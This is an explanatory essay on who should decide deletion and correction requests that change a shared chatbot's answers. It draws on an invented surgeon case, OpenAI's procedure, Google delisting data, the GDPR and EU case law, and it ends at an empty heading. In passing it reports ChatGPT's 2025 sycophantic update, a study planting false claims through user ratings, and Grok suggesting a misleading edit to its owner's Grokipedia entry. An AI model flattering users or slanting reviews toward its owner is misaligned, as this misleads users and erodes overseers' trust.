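# Who decides when one person's deletion or correction request changes a shared AI model for everyone

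## How one person's request can change everyone's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers millions of people from the same store of learned and looked-up information. When one person gets a fact about themselves deleted or corrected, the answer changes for other users too, and most of them will never know it was once different. OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, was dealing with such complaints by the spring of 2023. Who should decide them is still an open question.

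The following case is invented, but the positions of the three people in it are fairly common. In 2014, a medical board found that a surgeon, Dr Berg, had operated on someone without proper consent, and reprimanded her. When people ask a chatbot about her today, the second sentence of its answer mentions the finding. She wants it removed because it is old, nobody has complained since, and it drives patients away. A former patient wants it kept because anyone choosing a surgeon would want to know. In another city, there is a children's doctor with a clean record who is also called Dr Berg, and the chatbot sometimes confuses the two.

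The surgeon is the requester, the person who asks for the change. The operator is the company or body that runs the model and can change its answers. The model is shared, meaning that many people get answers from the same stored knowledge. The other users are the people who get those answers without having asked for any change, including the former patient and the children's doctor.

The surgeon wants erasure, meaning that information about her is no longer held or shown. If the chatbot had told people that the board suspended her, when the board had only reprimanded her, she could instead ask for a correction, which replaces one statement with another. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have inaccurate information about themselves corrected, which the law calls rectification,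 and in certain cases a right to have information about themselves erased. An operator has to judge what is true to grant a correction, but it can erase a statement without deciding whether the statement is true.

### Where a fact can sit

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of a removal request into three jobs. A requester submits it, an authorising party approves it, and an operator carries it out, though one party may do more than one of these. The dispute over who decides is about who the authorising party should be. How much that choice matters depends on which part of the service the operator then changes.

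If the operator deletes the 2014 finding from the training data, the text the model learned from, nobody's answers change at first because the model has already learned from the old text. The deletion affects everyone's answers once the operator trains a new model on the cleaned data. CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommends in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that operators tell requesters plainly whether they have understood a request to be about the training data or the model. Otherwise, a person may win a deletion and see no difference. Even a new model only loosely matches its training data. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a model can fail to retain a record that was in its training data, and can also produce a statement that never was.

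The weights are the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Changing them affects every user of that model, whatever product they use it through. It is also the hardest kind of change to target precisely. According to CNIL, each piece of training data makes only a diffuse contribution to the weights, and operators generally cannot yet find everything a model has retained about a person without that person's help. Retraining the model without the data is the most effective remedy, but it is so expensive that CNIL thinks an operator may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure from a large model. Researchers have cheaper methods that adjust a finished model: unlearning, which aims to make it behave as if it had not learned certain data, and knowledge editing, which changes its answer about one fact.

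Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and answer from what they find. When an answer comes from retrieval, the information may not be in the model's weights at all. CNIL warns that people can wrongly conclude that a model contains their data when the surrounding system has only fetched it from the web or from a collection of documents. If the sentence about Dr Berg comes from a newspaper's archive, an operator that stops fetching that page changes the answer for all its users whose questions would have led there. If the newspaper takes the page down, its own readers lose it too, as do the users of every other chatbot that fetched it. Copies can remain after the original is deleted, however. Xu and colleagues follow a document as the system cuts it into extracts, indexes them and stores finished answers for reuse. In their example,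 an old address survives in a stored answer after the operator has deleted the original record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, calls a request to forget "only a retrieval edit" if it does not reach every store of data derived from the original.

An output filter is a rule outside the model that blocks or alters certain answers without changing the model's weights. In late 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT broke off any conversation in which the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that a hard-coded filter was the cause and that at least five other names had the same effect, including those of two American law professors. The filter affected everyone who used ChatGPT, but not developers who reached OpenAI's models through the company's programming interface. OpenAI said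 that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name. The other names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

Chatbots can save a memory of what a person has told them, and this is the only place where a change affects that person's answers alone. If the former patient once described her operation in a chat, the service may bring it up with her again, and she can correct or delete the memory without consulting anyone. However, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the option "Don't mention this again" makes a mention less likely but does not remove the source. Remembered information may also affect the shared model, because OpenAI may use it to improve its models if the user has a personal account and has left the setting for this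 on.

### How one person's wish reaches the rest

Dr Berg's obvious course is a formal request. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anybody may make one, with or without an account. The requester supplies links to chats in which the information appears, reasons for removing it, and proof of identity. If OpenAI agrees, ChatGPT stops giving the information, but websites and search engines continue to show it. OpenAI weighs the requester's privacy against the public interest, including whether the information helps users "in assessing professional services and expertise". Information about a surgeon could easily meet that description, so Dr Berg's request might well fail. The form offers removal even when the complaint is that a statement is inaccurate, so someone who wants a false statement corrected may only get it removed.

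Something like this seems to have happened with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, reporters at Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could not produce his name at all. They suspect, reasonably, that his complaint led to the first of the name filters. If so, his valid objection to a false statement also kept other users from getting true statements about him, including that he had exposed the misconduct.

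People can also influence a shared model without making a request, by rating its answers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI trains later models on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and that if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them.

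Ratings from many users can change a model's answers for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, to the point of endorsing users' doubts and feeding their anger, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Those ratings came from many users and affected tone more than facts. It is less certain whether one determined person could change a model's factual answers for everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in small models through a single user's ratings, but the effect appeared mainly on multiple-choice tests, and the models' open-ended answers about facts seldom changed.

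The easiest way to change everyone's answers is to publish something on the open web, which needs nobody's permission. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were soon telling other people that he was a champion. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that this took about twenty minutes, and notes that the topic is easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it. An ordinary surgeon is also an easy topic to dominate, because hardly anyone has written about them. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain argued that a search engine at least shows readers whose website a claim comes from, so they can discount it, whereas people who use chatbots rarely click through to the source.

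Both sides in the Berg case could use this route. The surgeon could pay for a page that praises her and leaves out 2014, and the former patient could publish the board's finding on her own page. Neither would have to prove who she was or give a reason, and no one would weigh the public interest. Of these routes, only the formal request lets someone review the case and refuse.

### Four kinds of conflict

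The surgeon and her former patient agree on all the facts: the board met, found against the surgeon, and reprimanded her. They disagree about whether strangers should continue to hear about it, and more evidence about 2014 won't settle that, because the conflict is between the interests of the person described and those of the readers.

Correction requests can conflict when two people give different accounts of the same event. Suppose the surgeon and the anaesthetist blame each other for the missing consent form, so that a sentence clearing one of them accuses the other. Each can say that the chatbot holds inaccurate information about them and send in a correction request with documents attached. OpenAI tells requesters that it judges accuracy from what they send and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". The operator may therefore hear only one side, and may not know that there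 is another.

A change made for one person can also affect others with the same name. If the operator blocks the words "Dr Berg", the children's doctor disappears from the chatbot's answers along with the surgeon. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer and gets a refusal. A more selective deletion could hurt the namesake too. If the operator removes the hospital and the year but leaves a vague reference to disciplinary trouble, readers have less to help them tell the two doctors apart. CNIL suggests that operators let requesters supply extra details when several people share a name. This helps an operator find the right person's data, but it doesn't solve the problem of a filter that works on the name alone.

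Some disputed facts are not about any particular person. Suppose two countries claim the same valley, and people on each side want the chatbot to place it in theirs. The rights to erasure and correction don't help them, because both belong to individuals and cover only personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. A citizen of either country can still complain to the operator, but the operator has no duty under these rights to act on the complaint. That leaves ratings and web pages, where no one examines the claim in advance. This limit in the law is awkward because a border can matter to many more people than a surgeon's record does.

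### Writing a conflict down

Researchers who edit models write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *CollabEdit* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method for combining edits from several parties in one model, uses the example (Danielle Darrieux, spoke the language, French). The sentence about the surgeon becomes (Dr Berg, outcome of the 2014 hearing, reprimand).

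Two requests conflict when they have the same subject and relation but different objects. If s is the subject, r the relation and o the object the model gives now, the pair looks like this:

Request 1: (s, r, o → o₁)

Request 2: (s, r, o → o₂), where o₁ ≠ o₂

When o₁ and o₂ are the same, the requests overlap but don't conflict. The valley dispute counts as a conflict because one side asks for (the valley, belongs to, country A) and the other for (the valley, belongs to, country B). The two accounts of the consent form also count, with the surgeon's name as one object and the anaesthetist's as the other. Erasure counts too if a blank is treated as an object, since the surgeon then asks for a blank where the former patient asks for "reprimand".

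Requests about two people with the same name can conflict if a model or filter identifies people by name. The notation misses this because it treats the two doctors as separate subjects. Edits can also conflict when their subjects differ. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the next changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The edits contradict each other, but an operator that checked only for matching subjects and relations would miss the conflict because both differ.

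If nobody decides between two conflicting requests, the order of the edits can determine the outcome. Zheng and colleagues remark that when the edits come in different rounds, the later one overwrites the earlier, "naturally resolving the conflict". This may be fine as engineering, but in a dispute between a surgeon and her patient it means that whoever asked last wins, which gives each of them a reason to ask again. The later edit may not even fully erase the earlier one. *OneEdit* (2024) cites evidence that most of the editing methods then in use left traces of earlier edits, so that a model's weights could hold several conflicting versions of one fact.

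### Who might decide, and where the views part

One view is that the company that runs the model should decide, since it receives the requests and is the only party that can carry them out. Another is that data protection law should govern the decision, with regulators and courts able to overrule the company. A community of editors could decide instead, arguing publicly under written rules as Wikipedia's volunteers do. Or there may be no need for a single decider, if different users can get different answers to the same question.

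These views differ on whether an operator can change only the disputed fact or will also alter facts that nobody complained about. They also reflect different expectations about who can tell a false or abusive request from a sound one. They differ on who should speak for the users who made no request, if they address it at all. Finally, they differ on whether a decision will reach every copy of the fact, and whether anyone can undo it if it proves wrong.

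## The case for letting the company that runs the model decide

The operator will have to carry out the decision on Dr Berg's request, whoever makes it. Only its engineers can check whether the sentence about 2014 comes from the model's weights, a newspaper's page or a stored answer. A judge who wanted the sentence removed would have to ask the company whether that was possible and what else would change. If anyone else who decides must depend on the operator anyway, it is simplest to let the operator decide.

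The company that runs the model can probably also act fastest. Suppose a chatbot tells people that a surgeon lost her licence when the board only reprimanded her. She loses patients for as long as the chatbot repeats the error, and a lawsuit can take years. The company can act within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

The number of requests is another reason to let the company decide. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company's running count of people who ask it to remove search results about themselves, records about 178,000 new requests in the year to mid-February 2025, or some 3,400 a week. By comparison, the register of European regulators' joint decisions on cross-border cases holds a little more than 500 about erasure, according to *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report by the European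 Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit. Purely national cases would add to that total, but no court or regulator could hear thousands of new cases a week without becoming a very different institution. A company can hire reviewers and give them all the same criteria, so that they treat a surgeon in Lisbon as they would one in Helsinki.

CNIL warns that even the operator generally can't find everything a model has retained about a person, which weakens this argument.

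### What OpenAI asks and weighs

OpenAI's procedure is the fullest published example of a company deciding such requests for a chatbot. Dr Berg, or a representative with legal authority to act for her, opens the company's privacy portal and chooses the option to remove personal data from ChatGPT's responses. She has to supply the chat links and proof of identity, and explain precisely why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI also advises requesters to list any web addresses that ChatGPT cited. This is useful because an answer that came from a web search needs a different remedy from one that came from the model's weights. Staff may ask her follow-up questions.

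They then weigh nine factors:

| Factor | What OpenAI considers |
|---|---|
| Role in public life | Whether the person has a public or professional role, and whether the information relates to it |
| Accuracy | Whether the information is wrong, misleading or missing important context |
| Ongoing relevance | How old the information is, and whether it still describes the person's situation |
| Sensitivity | Whether it concerns matters such as health or religion |
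| Public interest | Whether it informs public debate or helps users judge someone's professional conduct |
| Impact on the individual | Whether it does unfair or lasting harm to private life, safety or opportunities |
| Official sources | Whether it comes from a public authority or register, and whether people still need access to it |
| Convictions, allegations and misconduct | What the outcome was, how long ago it was, and whether the public still has an interest in it |
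| Children | Whether the person was a child at the time |

No single factor is decisive, and one weighty factor can outweigh several on the other side. This lets reviewers handle cases nobody foresaw, but it also makes outcomes hard to predict, because two reviewers could follow the criteria faithfully and still disagree about the same surgeon. OpenAI's procedure includes no sample decisions to show requesters how reviewers tend to decide.

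Because OpenAI does not investigate disputed facts, the accuracy factor works best when a document, such as a court decision, settles the matter. In a dispute like the one over the consent form, a medical board can summon and question both the surgeon and the anaesthetist, while a reviewer at OpenAI has one person's account and the papers that person chose to attach.

A requester who thinks OpenAI has handled her case badly can complain to her local data protection authority. OpenAI's procedure sets no deadline, but European law does. According to the EDPB, an organisation normally has a month to respond to an erasure request and can take up to two more months if it tells the requester. So although an operator can act within days, a requester may have to wait up to three months for a response.

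Anthropic also acknowledges that people may have rights to object to its use of their data, or to have it erased or corrected. In a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic promises only "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, and warns that the complexity of its models may sometimes make this impossible. The warning is candid, but it poses a problem for the argument from control, because a company may be the only party able to change a model and still be unable to make the change that someone has a good reason to ask for.

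### Google's decade of private decisions

Chatbot operators have decided these requests for only a few years, but Google has decided similar ones since 2014, when a ruling by the EU's highest court gave people the right to ask for delisting, which removes a web page from the results of a search for their name. The information must be inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, and Google must take account of the public interest. OpenAI now uses similar grounds. Google's staff review each request by hand and email the requester a decision, with a brief explanation if they refuse.

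By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links. It had removed 3,028,798 links, or 51.3% of those it had decided on, and refused to remove 2,876,931. The remaining 900,000 or so are probably links Google was still reviewing or had asked for more information about. More than 27,000 requests arrived in the first week, when nobody had experience of applying the test. Whether or not Google decided well, it is hard to imagine another institution that could have started deciding requests that week.

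Some refusals have routine causes, such as duplicate links. Others rest on the public interest. Google considers, among other things, whether a page concerns the requester's professional life, a past crime or a political office, and whether it is journalism or a government document. For example, Google removed 12 links about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's flyer, because the person had been a student at the time and was not involved in politics. It kept 11 links about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice because the politician still had a public role. In a Belgian case, it kept four news articles about someone sentenced in 2006 to seven years in prison for sexual abuse, citing the severity of the crime among other reasons.

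Google has been removing a larger share of the links people ask it to remove. By early 2018, it had received 655,000 requests and agreed to remove 43.4% of the links, according to Meyer's *People Have Asked Google to Remove 2.4 Million Links About Them* (2018). The overall share had risen to 51.3% by 2025, so Google must have removed roughly 57% of the links it decided on in between. Demand is still growing in at least one country. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, and that Google approved about half.

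The roughly even overall removal rate is a poor guide to Dr Berg's chances because it mixes easy cases with hard ones. Google removed about 86% of the links that people complained about on one French directory site, but only about 34% of those on YouTube. In an earlier study by Google researchers, which Meyer summarises, a third of the links led to social media and directories, and only a fifth to news articles and government websites. Most of that fifth concerned the requester's legal history. A surgeon's disciplinary record belongs with the news and government links, where the public interest is much stronger than in somebody's old telephone number.

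A mistaken removal from a chatbot also harms readers more than a mistaken delisting. Google hides a page only from searches for the person's name, so someone who searches for the hospital and the operation can still find it. When OpenAI grants a request, it promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses, whatever the user asked. Google's record is therefore good evidence that a company can handle an enormous number of delisting requests, but weaker evidence that a company can be trusted to decide what a chatbot leaves out of every response.

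### How other organisations handle erasure

Google has had an unusual amount of practice with erasure requests. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how a much wider range of organisations handle them, and 764 responded: 431 public bodies, 325 private ones and 8 that fitted neither description. The EDPB lists public administration, health, education, finance and retail as the sectors that supplied the most answers, so this was not a study of AI firms. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years.

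Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it high. Seventeen found organisations whose procedure for erasure requests was missing, incomplete or neglected. More than a dozen reported trouble with the exceptions, the grounds on which the law lets an organisation refuse. Some organisations applied an exception automatically, without looking at the individual case. Some online newspapers and similar outlets refused requests by citing freedom of expression, without any record of weighing it against the requester's privacy. Some organisations could not tell the authorities how many requests they had refused.

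However, the authorities that carried out enforcement actions found the refusals justified overall. These findings are compatible, because an organisation that must keep certain records by law can rightly refuse to erase them without weighing competing interests. The Board guesses that organisations that refuse most requests can usually rely on one of the exceptions.

An AI company's decisions are seldom that easy. No law obliges OpenAI to keep telling people about a surgeon's reprimand, so its reviewers have to weigh the competing interests, which the authorities found organisations doing badly. But the authorities generally found larger organisations better prepared than small ones, and private organisations better prepared than public ones. A big AI company would therefore probably handle procedure better than the average town council, though the survey gives no reason to expect better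 judgment from it.

### Review by the company's own model

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, leaves even more to the operator. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles. A reader who finds a mistake can highlight the passage and suggest a change through a form, and Grok approves or rejects the suggestion and records the outcome in a public log.

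In the first few months, the median wait for a decision on a suggested Grokipedia edit was about three minutes, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism cited in DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026). Their own analysis of 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages found that Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual ones. The Tow Center's analysis in CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok accepted its own suggestions slightly less often than people's, at two thirds compared with 70%.

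Grok did not always hold suggestions to one standard, though having a single reviewer for everybody should at least ensure that. Robert Hart of The Verge, in an article reproduced as techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, described Grok rejecting a suggestion as unnecessary and then accepting a similar one worded differently. A requester who knows this can keep rewording her request until Grok accepts it.

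Reviews of suggested edits stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had suggested the same edit, and all of these suggestions went unreviewed. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting and xAI had announced nothing. The log was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite of the articles in March, the system relabelled many approved edits as rejected, including nine of the ten that readers had made to the actress Prunella Scales's entry in launch week, although the new wording seemed to be in the article.

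CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that Grok was processing suggestions again by the end of September. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) describes a later redesign, with a new home page that lists the latest edits. For about five months before Grok resumed, someone with a false biography on Grokipedia could file a suggestion and get no answer. Most suggestions there are routine updates and few resemble Dr Berg's, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a company weighs privacy against the public interest. It is more relevant to the argument from speed. An operator can decide in three minutes, but it can also stop deciding without telling anyone, and the people waiting had no way within the site to make it start again.

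### A judge in its own cause

An obvious objection is that the company has its own interests. Granting a request takes work and may leave a gap in the product, while refusing one may bring a complaint or a lawsuit. Brian Hood got his filter after he threatened to sue, but the threat has no bearing on what other users ought to know. The interest can also be more personal. CJR reports that on 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's Grokipedia entry that the files on Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. There is no evidence that anyone at xAI asked for this, but readers have good reason to want someone else to check when a company's model reviews the entry about the company's owner.

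Defenders of the operator can fairly reply that such cases are rare. OpenAI has nothing to gain or lose from whether patients learn about Dr Berg's reprimand, so it is more neutral than either the surgeon or her former patient. Google refuses almost half of the requests it receives, so it is clearly not granting everything to avoid trouble. A requester who is refused can go to a regulator, so the company is not the final judge of its own conduct.

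That last safeguard protects only the person making the request, though. The surgeon will know if OpenAI refuses her request and can complain, but OpenAI's procedure doesn't provide for telling the former patient if it agrees, so the patient can hardly contest the decision. A company that wanted as few complaints as possible would therefore grant doubtful requests. Google's rising removal rate could be a sign of this, or it could mean that more people are asking about directory entries, which are easy to grant. We can't tell which from the totals.

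Nobody writes in on behalf of readers, and experienced requesters may benefit most from this lack of an opponent. In the early years of delisting, about a thousand requesters, 0.25% of the total, made 15% of the requests. Meyer notes that many of the most frequent requesters were law firms and reputation managers. They know the criteria and can write their requests to fit them.

Outsiders also depend on the company for the evidence. Google chooses which sample decisions to publish and counts the requests and links itself. Its notes in *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* show that it stopped counting spam requests in 2017, and that in 2019 it found an error and took 65,063 links off the total. Both changes look reasonable, and Google deserves credit for publishing them, but nobody can tell from the counts whether the right links came down. An operator could meet much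 of the objection without giving up the decision, by letting independent reviewers check a random sample of its refusals and removals, and by letting someone outside the company decide any request that concerns the company or its owners.

### Dr Berg's request

On OpenAI's criteria, Dr Berg will probably lose. The finding is accurate, comes from an official body, and concerns how she does her job. The public-interest factor also weighs against her, since the choice of a surgeon matters so much to patients. In her favor, she can point out that twelve years have passed without another complaint and that she is losing patients because of the finding. Still, a reviewer may well think that operating on someone without proper consent outweighs both points. She would have the same difficulty if she asked Google to delist a news report of the finding, since Google's reasons for refusing include a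 link to the requester's professional life.

The result isn't certain, because a reviewer who thought a single reprimand had lost its relevance after twelve years could grant her request and still follow all nine factors. The operator is also better placed than anyone to offer a compromise. Dr Berg objects partly because the chatbot mentions the finding in the second sentence of its answer to people who merely typed her name. The company could have the chatbot mention it further down, with the date and the fact that no complaint has followed, or only when people ask about her record. OpenAI's form offers only removal, so the company would have to be willing to go beyond its own procedure.

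The children's doctor has a much better case. She can send in her clean record, and a reviewer can see without investigating that the finding is false about her. The former patient has no part in the process. If OpenAI refuses the surgeon's request, the patient gets what she wanted without learning that it was ever in doubt. The surgeon can take the refusal to her local data protection authority, and the company's decision is then no longer final.

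## The case for letting data protection law, regulators and courts decide

People who want the law to decide think a company's decision should always be open to challenge, however well the company does its job. They see a person's claim over information about herself as a right, not a favour for a company to grant. When that right conflicts with other people's right to know, they think only a public body that answers to the law may choose between them.

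The view has a constitutional basis in the EU. Article 8 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have data about them corrected, and requires an independent authority to supervise compliance. The former patient also has a fundamental right at stake, the freedom to receive information under Article 11. In 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that brings test cases, applied the view to chatbots when it complained about OpenAI, arguing that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around" (Fortune, 2024).

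The law still lets the operator decide first. The ruling that created delisting, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), allows people to send their requests directly to the operator, which must examine them on their merits. If the operator refuses, the person can take the request to a regulator or court. So this view differs from the previous one mainly in who writes the criteria and who makes the final decision.

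### Correction, erasure and restriction

Article 16 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected "without undue delay" and to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. OpenAI's removal form offers nothing like the right to completion. A surgeon who accepts that the board reprimanded her could use that right to ask for the chatbot's answers to include the fact that nobody has complained since.

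Article 17 covers erasure, and a requester needs one of six grounds:

| Ground for erasure | Could Dr Berg use it against a chatbot's operator? |
|---|---|
| The operator no longer needs the data for its original purpose | Perhaps, if she can show that a 2014 reprimand no longer helps people who are choosing a surgeon |
| The person withdraws consent, and the operator has no other legal basis | No, because the operator never relied on her consent |
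| The person objects, and the operator has no overriding reason to continue | Yes, and this is her best ground |
| The operator has used the data unlawfully | Perhaps, if a regulator finds that the operator had no legal basis for using it |
| Another law requires erasure | Only if such a law exists in her country and binds the operator |
| An online service collected the data from a child | No |

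The third ground depends on Article 21, which lets people object for reasons related to their own situation when an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" rather than consent. Once Dr Berg objects, the burden is on the operator to prove that it has compelling reasons that override her interests.

Article 17 has five exceptions, which let an organisation keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for archives, research or statistics, or for legal claims. The medical board could rely on its public task to keep its own record of the hearing, and a newspaper could rely on freedom of expression to keep its report. A chatbot's operator would probably also cite freedom of expression and information, on behalf of users who want to know about their surgeon. Article 17 doesn't specify how much those users' interest should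 count. The European Data Protection Board found that organisations were struggling with the exceptions and suggested that regulators issue more guidance. When the Board reported, the Court of Justice had yet to decide several cases about when people can demand erasure and when organisations can refuse.

Article 18 covers the period before anyone has decided the dispute. A person who disputes the accuracy of data, or objects to its use, can have the organisation restrict it, which means storing the data but not otherwise using it. A chatbot would presumably have to stop repeating the disputed sentence while the operator checked. The operator could keep using the data only for certain reasons, such as protecting another person's rights or an important public interest.

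Restriction makes good sense when a chatbot has invented a crime, because other users lose nothing by not seeing the claim for a few weeks. It is harder to defend when the statement is true. Dr Berg could object, and people choosing a surgeon during those weeks might not hear about what happened in 2014, even if she eventually lost. The operator can refuse a request if it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but hers is neither.

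### How courts have struck the balance

In 1998, the newspaper La Vanguardia printed two announcements of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to those pages. In March 2010, he filed the complaint that led to the *Google Spain* case. He asked the Spanish data protection authority to make the newspaper remove or alter the pages and to make Google stop linking to them. He said the debt proceedings had ended years earlier and were now irrelevant.

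The authority refused Costeja González's request against the newspaper, which had printed the announcements on a ministry's orders to attract bidders, but granted his request against Google. Google took the case to court. Costeja González and the Spanish and Italian governments argued that a person could suppress links to true, lawfully published information. Google, the European Commission and the governments of Greece, Austria and Poland argued that a person couldn't do so just because the information might harm them or they wanted it forgotten.

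The Court found for him in May 2014. It reasoned that a search for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life, which would otherwise be very hard to put together, and that this intrudes on privacy more than a page in a newspaper's archive does. Even accurate data can become unlawful to use once it is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive "in the light of the time that has elapsed". The person's rights therefore normally override both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the person's name. The public's interest can outweigh those rights for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life. The requester doesn't have to show that the link is harmful. Sixteen years had passed since the auction, and the Court saw no special public interest in it, though it left the Spanish court to confirm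 this.

Five years later, in *GC and Others v CNIL*, the Court considered more sensitive information. Google had rejected four unconnected requests to remove links, and CNIL had agreed with Google each time because it thought the public's right to information prevailed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest ‘Right To Be Forgotten’ Cases*. GC objected to a link to a satirical photomontage of her, according to the European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019). The other three objected to links about, respectively, a past role in the Church of Scientology, an investigation into party funding that had ended without a conviction, and a conviction for sexually assaulting children.

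In *GC v Google* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU set a stricter test for sensitive data, which includes information about religion, sex life and criminal proceedings. A search engine operator may refuse to remove a link to such data only if keeping it is strictly necessary to protect other users' freedom of information. If the page describes an earlier stage of criminal proceedings and is now out of date, the operator also has to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence and how the proceedings ended, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. The Court left the French courts to apply the test to the four requests.

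They also held that an operator allowed to keep the links must still arrange its results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with the most up-to-date information first. A chatbot could do the same by giving the outcome of a case before the accusation.

*Hurbain v Belgium* (2023) concerned a newspaper's own archive and came before a different court, the European Court of Human Rights. In 1994, the Belgian newspaper Le Soir named a doctor as the driver in a car accident that killed two people. A court convicted him in 2000, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, the Belgian procedure for clearing a criminal record. Le Soir put its archive online in 2008, and a search for his name brought up the article. After the newspaper refused to anonymise it, a Belgian court ordered its publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name in the online version with an X.

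Hurbain argued that the order violated press freedom. The judges disagreed by twelve votes to five. They set out seven criteria:

- the nature of the archived information
- the time since the events and since publication
- whether the information still matters today
- whether the person is well known, and how he has behaved since
- the harm that continued availability does to him
- how easy the archive is to reach
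- the effect of the change on freedom of expression, and on the press in particular

The driver was a private individual, nearly twenty years had passed, and his name would remain in the newspaper's paper archive. The Belgian court had also held that the fact that he was a doctor didn't justify naming him so long afterwards.

None of the three cases involved a chatbot. The reasoning in *Google Spain* still applies well to one, because a chatbot asked about a surgeon writes the structured overview itself and the user doesn't have to open any pages. The remedy is a looser fit, because delisting affects only searches for a person's name. A regulator that followed the ruling closely would keep the 2014 finding out of answers to "Who is Dr Berg?" but leave it in answers to a question about disciplinary findings at her hospital.

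### Does a model contain personal data?

Articles 16 to 18 apply only to personal data, so they cover a model's weights only if the weights contain some. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that they don't. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and learns numerical relationships between them. According to the authority, the model contains no record about Dr Berg, and the sentence about her is generated only when somebody asks. On this view, she could demand a change to the chatbot's output but had no rights over the weights.

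The European Data Protection Board took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of people in the training set, and also very unlikely that ordinary questions would bring such data out, even by accident. Regulators have to assess each model separately, considering all the means someone might reasonably use. CNIL applies this test and concludes that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, since they can give information about people, especially public figures.

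The Board's test is better than the Hamburg authority's because it depends on what people can get out of the model. The Hamburg authority is largely right about how models work, but that doesn't settle the legal question. A compressed photograph doesn't contain a face in any one number either, yet it still holds information about the person in it. If a model reliably completes "In 2014, the board reprimanded Dr..." with the right name, the arrangement of the numbers makes little difference to the person named.

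For other users, the dispute is about how much one person's request can change. Under the Hamburg view, a regulator can make each chatbot's operator change its own answers, but the model and the answers of other products built on it stay the same. Under the Board's view, a request can apply to the model's weights, so a single decision could change the answers people get from every product that uses them.

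California settled by statute that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, through AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's Consumer Privacy Act. Dr Berg would still be worse off there than in Europe, because the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person herself, and the Act excludes publicly available information such as government records. A medical board's published finding would most likely fall outside the Act. California therefore protects other users' access to public records by a general rule, while European law leaves that access to be weighed in each case.

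### How much the law asks of an operator

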